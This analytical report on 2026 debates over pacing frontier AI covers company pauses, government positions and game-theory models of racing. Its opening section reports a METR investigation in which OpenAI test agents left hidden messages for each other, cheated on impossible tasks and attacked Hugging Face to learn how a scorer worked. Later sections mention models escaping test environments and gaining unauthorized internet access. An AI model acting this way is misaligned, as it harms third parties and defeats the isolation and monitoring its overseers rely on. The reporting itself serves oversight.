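METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared tool for installing software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

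The agents worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up their message board. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they found those answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never added such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

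The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable. The motive for the attack is therefore less certain than its scale.

The attack caused little damage. Amodei fears that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This forecast is his own, since METR studied only what the agents did. In the option-value model, the incident supports waiting because it makes a catastrophe look more likely and gives researchers a real failure to learn from.

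### Who agreed, and to what

Altman agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, Hindustan Times reported. In a longer statement, covered in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that pacing does not mean stopping. He accepted that safety work would slow progress and thought this was worth it. But he did not say how much OpenAI would slow down or whether it would accept a fixed limit.

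This was not a sudden conversion. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might collectively agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. On the day of the employees' letter in July 2026, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

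Musk's reply was "Dario is right," by which he could have meant all three steps or only the general worry. His company, xAI, was the company thezvi had found missing from the July letter. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also expressed support, and mentions a new commitment to evaluators from Altman but none from Hassabis or Musk. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" for the sake of alignment.

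The only specific promise a rival made in response to Amodei's essay at the time was to let evaluators in. AI's leaders had not agreed on a speed, though someone who read that they had agreed to slow down could easily have thought so.

### Who objected

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. He is more optimistic than Amodei about where AI is heading. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Meta's chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the letter called only for the tools to slow AI, so signing it is compatible with Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated slowdown.

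The technology investor David Sacks also argued against the idea. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed two questions from the dispute: whether product liability law is enough to keep AI companies careful, and how many cancer cures would be lost to an 18-month pause. Lawsuits give companies a reason to take care, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability law.

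The point about cancer cures is a serious objection to a long pause, but a much weaker one to the delays companies have adopted, which have lasted weeks.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher on the podcast, preferred pacing to a pause but argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which is a practical problem for any speed limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score usually means a more capable model. But companies also improve models after pretraining, for example by rewarding them for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss that progress.

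### What the companies held back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in some circumstances regardless of what its rivals did, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. By June it was offering to slow down only if its rivals did too. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

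Three later delays didn't depend on rivals:

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it planned to release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its Astra model could be critically dangerous at hacking |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal model had gained unauthorized internet access |
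| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no specific incident behind the decision |

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring, while smaller training runs continued. Staff were expected to stop any activity that caused a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

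A month later OpenAI had to pause again after its agents probed government sites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

Both of OpenAI's pauses were real and required some sacrifice, but they were mostly for fixing problems, not for slowing AI development overall. OpenAI came closer to a lasting change in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause. The paper calls for developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation. OpenAI calls such rigor an aspiration for now. If OpenAI refused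 to continue a run whenever the argument was too weak, it would be pacing itself, because its speed would depend on its progress in safety.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. But thezvi complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

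A separate METR study, based on Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviews with employees, gives some idea of what outsiders can find. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also found that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration.

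Anthropic's redactions to the study prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason for some secrecy, but a company that wanted to hide how fast it was going could give the same reason.

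Much of the doubling happened before Amodei gave his advice, so it isn't evidence that he ignored it. But it does indicate how much Anthropic would have to slow down. If the company made no progress for six weeks of the coming year and worked at its new speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at its old speed.

### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of his essay. He proposed that legislation should do five things:

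- require companies to assess the risks of their models
- require testing and audits by government agencies or organizations they license
- put independent evaluators inside companies
- limit the speed of AI research by AI, to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security

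The last of these would let regulators halt a particular model, but Amodei rejects a general pause. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this.

Only the first reason depends on who joins the pause. If China and every other developer joined, Amodei would no longer have to fear falling behind, but he might still oppose the pause for the other two reasons. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would. The answer matters because a leader who wants a pause but fears rivals should work hard for a treaty, while one who thinks pausing is a mistake in itself has no use for such a treaty.

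Anthropic also set itself some limits. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei calls this rule an experiment. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

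Six weeks is a long time in the race between companies. Amodei points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

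The difference comes from what each figure measures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or worldwide. One late training run postpones that date only if everything else was waiting for it. Anthropic's researchers can continue with smaller experiments, perhaps on chips the big run would have used, and other companies can continue at full speed. Nobody can yet check the model's estimate of 2 to 3 days, but it would be more surprising if the date moved by the full six weeks.

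It is also hard to verify that Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed for its share offering on 26 October, which disclosed that it had recently delayed a pretraining run by more than a month to protect its models from theft. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay probably happened. But the disclosure also means the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei announced it.

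### What it costs to slow down alone

A company that is three months ahead of its closest rival loses half its lead if it stops alone for six weeks, but none of it if the two agree to stop together.

Antitrust law makes an agreement between AI companies to slow down risky. US law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements let them raise prices and stop competing. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to train fewer models, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if their motive was safety. Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down on its own, but doing so hurts its business more than slowing down together with its competitors would.

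Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between AI companies need government support, while Altman says that companies don't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. They can both be right, because Altman was talking about starting work on things like independent audits, and the hardest case for Amodei is a shared limit on the speed of AI development. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other.

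OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. But the competitive harm from slowing down alone is easy to exaggerate. Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November, raising $81 billion.

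### New evidence, staff, shares or rivals?

New evidence best explains OpenAI's pauses, each of which followed a specific failure. It also partly explains Amodei's change of mind. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he already wanted mandatory testing in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and thought tougher rules might become necessary. The attack seems to have moved him further in the same direction. But Zuckerberg could read about the same attack and wasn't persuaded, so evidence can't be the only explanation.

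Pressure from employees could explain the timing of Amodei's first essay, but less well than it first appears. Amodei had already signed the employees' letter in July. OpenAI's August pause came about three weeks before Coxon resigned, and by the time of the essay Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Executives and employees may simply have been reacting to the same events. Employees can also influence companies without petitions, by choosing where to work. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

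A more cynical explanation is that warnings about powerful AI were marketing for Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic published its first essay two months before the offering, and investors might well pay more for a company whose product sounds frighteningly powerful. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after that essay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay.

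That rise is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the shares the same day, when MSCI was adding them to its stock indexes. The second essay also came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic had sold its shares. Before the sale, investors had read about the delay in the prospectus's risk section, which warned that safety measures could cost the company revenue and slow it down compared with competitors. The explanation fits OpenAI poorly, since OpenAI put off its own share offering while it worked on safety.

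The wish to bind rivals explains the proposals better. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, while Anthropic's own rule is 14 days. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. If everyone had to slow down equally, the leading companies would stay ahead, and Alberto thinks it will be hard for anyone to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta, which is behind, is opposed. But Musk's company is also behind, and he said Amodei was right.

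Amodei could want to bind rivals and still be sincere, so his support for rules that would inconvenience Anthropic itself is better evidence of his motives. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have obeyed every regulation. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for one national rulebook and immunity for following it. Amodei's positions suggest that he wants more than to hold back competitors, though supporting a future law requires little of Anthropic until Congress passes one.

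### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter. Some signatories were safety researchers and others want AI to go faster, so signing did not imply support for delay.

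Amodei answers much of this criticism in his second essay, published twelve days later. He argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for safety, though he admits to many mistakes. His strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

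Amodei also says that the strategy works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Thezvi argues that, if so, Anthropic could slow down, put less pressure on its rivals to race, and still keep some influence over them. Whether this would be a good trade depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose, which Amodei doesn't estimate.

Some critics go further and accuse Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI. Amodei replied at length on X to the latest of these accusations, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Thezvi thinks Anthropic has no such plan because it has no plan at all.

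Amodei's most important answer is his promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point. Anthropic's earlier commitments to pause didn't last, and a promise that depends on what its leaders believe is even harder for outsiders to enforce.

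## How do governments weigh delay against the race?

The United States, China and the European Union have all acknowledged risks from advanced AI, but none wants to slow its own AI development. In autumn 2026, Donald Trump changed his tone on the risks considerably but barely changed his position on how fast to develop AI.

### From "hoax" to "too super"

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei proposed one. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A day later, on 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

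Other Republicans talked more about China than about whether the danger was real. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they create, but warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). Someone could share Bessent's view and still consider AI very dangerous if they thought coming second would be worse.

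By November, Trump was speaking more openly about the dangers. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Back in Washington the next day, he announced that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

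Reporters disagree about which kind of regulation Trump opposed in Shenzhen. Daily Sabah quoted him as against "any form of globalist regulation", while Bloomberg quoted "robust regulation". The difference matters because someone who opposes only globalist regulation could still accept a strict American law, though Trump hasn't proposed one. "Globalist" seems more likely, since Trump had attacked a "globalist scheme" to control AI at the UN in September, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also fits.

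### What the White House accord asks of companies

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control that each company should put in place:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they follow human intentions, during both training and use. These cover hacking and biological and chemical threats.
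2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The attention to hacking followed several failures during testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models escaped test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

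The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. Some important companies also stayed out, including Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

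None of the four layers limits speed. A company that found and fixed its problems quickly could comply with the accord while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. The accord could still slow a company indirectly if an auditor found a serious fault and executives paused training to repair it, as OpenAI was doing that same week, but the signatories didn't promise to pause then. The text leaves open turning the four layers into law later, which would at least let regulators punish a company that ignored its auditor.

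### The hotline with China

Four days before the accord, Trump and Xi agreed at the end of a summit in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents" in an otherwise nearly identical text, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American term now covers all AI, so the talks aren't specifically about superintelligence.

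The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

An incident channel is useful once something has gone wrong. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American power grid, Chinese officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, perhaps before the United States retaliated. But the channel doesn't let either government see what the other's companies are training, so it would do little to help enforce a slowdown. Trump wasn't seeking a slowdown, and before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

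Earlier talks between the United States and China achieved little. Officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue under the next US president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent announced a broader understanding in November 2026, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds few details (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Even if both sides keep the agreement, it limits how armies use AI, not how quickly companies develop it.

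### China: human control without a slowdown

Chinese officials were planning for a loss of control over AI well before Amodei's essay. In September 2024, China's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework that covered the possibility of a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A revision a year later added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In July 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

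When Amodei proposed slowing down, Chinese officials and state media mostly treated it as a plot against China. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial covered by The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). According to ABC Color, the editorial objected to three of his proposals: stopping the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, cracking down on companies that train their models on the answers of better ones, and making models harder to steal. The foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

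China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It also suggested that the American companies wanted to keep investors excited. But it supported cooperation between the two countries "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

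The Chinese complaint has some basis. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei argued for slowing down and for tighter controls on chips for China in the same essay. An official in Beijing could reasonably read this as asking China to fall further behind before negotiating. Amodei would answer that if American companies slowed down without those controls, Chinese companies might overtake them.

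Chinese warnings about AI became much starker in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers, jacquesthibs adds, may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

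The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that devotes much more space to poor countries' lack of access to AI. Like Amodei, the author worries that AI is advancing faster than people can govern it, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The author wants to speed up governance instead, with better tools for detecting risks and "red lines" that developers must not cross. Industry would keep reasonable room to experiment. To build trust, countries would begin with subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which are far less sensitive than inspections of one another's data centers.

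A few people do argue in Chinese state media for developing AI slowly. In *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (China Daily, February 2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first. The newspaper noted that these weren't necessarily its own views.

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Standards that covered training could delay a new model if it had to pass tests before development continued, but it's too early to tell whether they will. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, which would bring it closer to the recursive self-improvement Amodei wants to limit.

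### Europe regulates AI and worries about falling behind

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already sets binding rules for frontier AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. This is much closer to an off switch than anything in the White House accord. But the Commission could only take the model off the European market, and the developer could keep training its successor in California or Hangzhou.

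In public, European leaders talk at least as much about catching up. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Dublin on 13 November that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. She thought the wider goal of technological independence would take at least €500 billion. Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe risked falling further behind and proposed raising its share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, EUbusiness reported.

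A government can regulate frontier models and build more data centers at the same time. Strict rules are easier for the EU to adopt because most of the companies they burden are foreign, but this also limits the EU's influence over how fast AI develops.

| Government | What officials or state media say about risk | What they say about pace |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A "hoax" in September; possibly "too super" by November | Stay ahead of China, with no slowdown |
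| China | AI could escape human control and threaten human survival | Keep developing AI, with red lines and room to experiment |
| European Union | The most capable models can create systemic risks | Catch up with the United States and China |

In September, a group of world leaders proposed international control over AI, but the United States and China didn't join them, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"*. Those two countries could do the most to slow frontier AI. In November, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

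### When racing is always the best choice

Johnson argues against a moratorium on the assumption that it would leave the United States worse off. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, is a way to check when that is true. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), philosophers and AI governance researchers modeled two countries that can each race toward superintelligence or pause.

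When the countries are evenly matched, each has a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, but if only one races, its chance rises to about 82%. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that nobody can control the superintelligence it builds. A country that pauses works more slowly but completely safely. Winning safely is worth 100 points, losing safely is worth nothing, and uncontrolled superintelligence hurts both countries equally, whoever built it.

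Suppose first that uncontrolled superintelligence would cost each country 100 points. A country that races alone can then expect 0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100), or about 57 points. The formulas in the paper give these results, with the American score first:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| **United States races** | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

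If China pauses, the United States gets 57 points by racing and 50 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 28 by racing and 6 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both countries race and get 28 points each, although they would get 50 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

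### When a moratorium is in each country's interest

A loss of control could be much worse than losing a race, so Roussel and colleagues let its cost rise. A country's expected points then change as follows:

| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 50 for pausing, 57 for racing | 6 for pausing, 28 for racing | Race |
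| 500 points | 50 for pausing, 8 for racing | −43 for pausing, −33 for racing | Do what the rival does |
| 1,000 points | 50 for pausing, −53 for racing | −104 for pausing, −108 for racing | Pause |

Whatever the other does, each country should race if the cost is below about 160 points and pause if it is above about 890. Between those figures, each country wants to make the same choice as the other. Both would prefer a moratorium, and neither would gain by breaking it, but each has to trust the other to keep it.

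The upper threshold is so high because pausing alone lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since the country that keeps racing will probably win anyway. A mutual pause removes the risk entirely, so it is worth keeping even if a catastrophe would be much less harmful.

The result changes if one country is ahead. Suppose the United States would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike. Once the cost passes about 135 points, the United States should pause whatever China does, because it would probably still win at a slower pace. China, however, should keep racing against a paused United States until the cost reaches about 360 points. At 300 points, for example, the United States would pause while China raced to overtake it.

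This supports part of the Chinese objection to Amodei's plan. Export controls that widened the American lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down but give China more reason to race. Making defeat less harmful would help both sides. If the loser could still expect 30% of the winner's benefits, evenly matched countries would keep a mutual pause at a loss of about 80 points instead of 160. A credible promise to share AI's benefits could therefore make a moratorium easier to reach.

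### How well does the model fit the real race?

The lower threshold of 160 points is easy to meet, because a leader only has to think that losing control would be somewhat worse than winning would be good. Most people would surely rate human extinction as far worse than that. If governments keep racing, they probably don't accept the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. With a 1% risk and everything else the same, the harm from losing control would have to reach about 3,800 points before a mutual pause was worth keeping. The argument for a moratorium therefore depends as much on how likely governments think a catastrophe is as on how bad they think it would be.

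The model also assumes that both governments rate the danger equally. Suppose Chinese leaders rate it at 500 points and American leaders rate it at 100. The Americans will race whatever China does, so the Chinese should race too, despite their fears. One skeptical government is therefore enough to keep both racing. In this model, the *Qiushi* essay's warning about human survival can't lead to a moratorium while an American president thinks the danger is a hoax. Trump's later doubts would help only if they were serious enough to change what he wants.

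Even two frightened governments would each need to know whether the other had stopped. If a government rates the harm it fears at 500 points, pausing is the better choice when the chance that its rival is also pausing exceeds about 20%. At 200 points, that chance has to be about 79%. Very frightened leaders could therefore accept a moratorium with weak inspections, while moderately worried ones would need strong evidence that nobody was cheating. The US–China incident channel can't provide that evidence, but inspectors in data centers might.

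Another generous assumption in the model is that if a country pauses and still wins the race, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. A pause in the model is therefore more like very careful development than a permanent ban, under which nobody would win. If a pause only halved the risk, from 15% to 7.5%, the cost needed to sustain a mutual pause would rise from about 160 points to 380.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications, including that there are only two governments and each chooses only once. More competitors would probably make a moratorium harder to keep. Repeated choices could make it easier, since a country that caught its rival cheating could start racing again before it had lost too much ground. Governments can also choose something between racing and pausing, such as developing AI with stronger safeguards, but the researchers expect this to be the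 best choice only in a narrow range of circumstances.

They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. But much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The warnings from China and Trump's talk of guardrails in November 2026 are better evidence, but neither government has yet followed them with a limit on development.

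### What do lawmakers want, and do they understand the public?

There is much less survey evidence on officials than on the public. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI. Support among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, but remained higher among Democrats. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The surveys are a weak guide to views on delay, because an official can want rules on privacy or fairness without wanting frontier companies to slow down. Local officials also have little power over those companies.

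It's also unclear whether lawmakers know how worried their voters are about AI. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron found that American state politicians in both parties overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. If politicians make the same mistake about AI, they probably underestimate how many voters want regulation. But worry about AI doesn't divide the parties as neatly as gun control does, so the mistake may not carry over. Researchers could find out by asking legislators to guess what share of their constituents think AI is moving too fast, then polling those constituents.

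Some members of Congress want a halt. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The Sanders–Casar bill would do both. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a milder bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing program before deploying them. The program could hold back a product's release, but not the training of the next model.

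Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Bills that Congress hasn't passed also expire when its current term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

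## Which information and messages change people's minds?

Headlines, articles and talks can make people more worried about AI, and in at least one experiment an article raised support for a pause. Researchers know much less about which messages get people to act, or how long the effects last.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans from online panels. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

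On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, although the paper's abstract says it did worst in every demographic group.

This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, is good at ranking messages because respondents can't rate all of them as compelling. But it reveals little about how well any message works. If a jobs message would get 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and an extinction message would get 25, respondents could consistently pick the extinction message as weaker, even though a campaign that used it would do nearly as well. The study had no control group that saw no messages, and nobody in it signed anything, so the scores can't show how many people each message would mobilize.

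A message about AI can move people without making them support delay. Someone moved by a message about jobs might sign a petition for retraining and not care how fast frontier models improve. And many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast will never write to a politician about it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues caution that people's views on a subject don't translate directly into action. Jobs may be an example. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, often because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

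Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what campaigners could say. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. A better message about extinction might have scored higher, although theme generally mattered more than style.

### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction did badly:

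- Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

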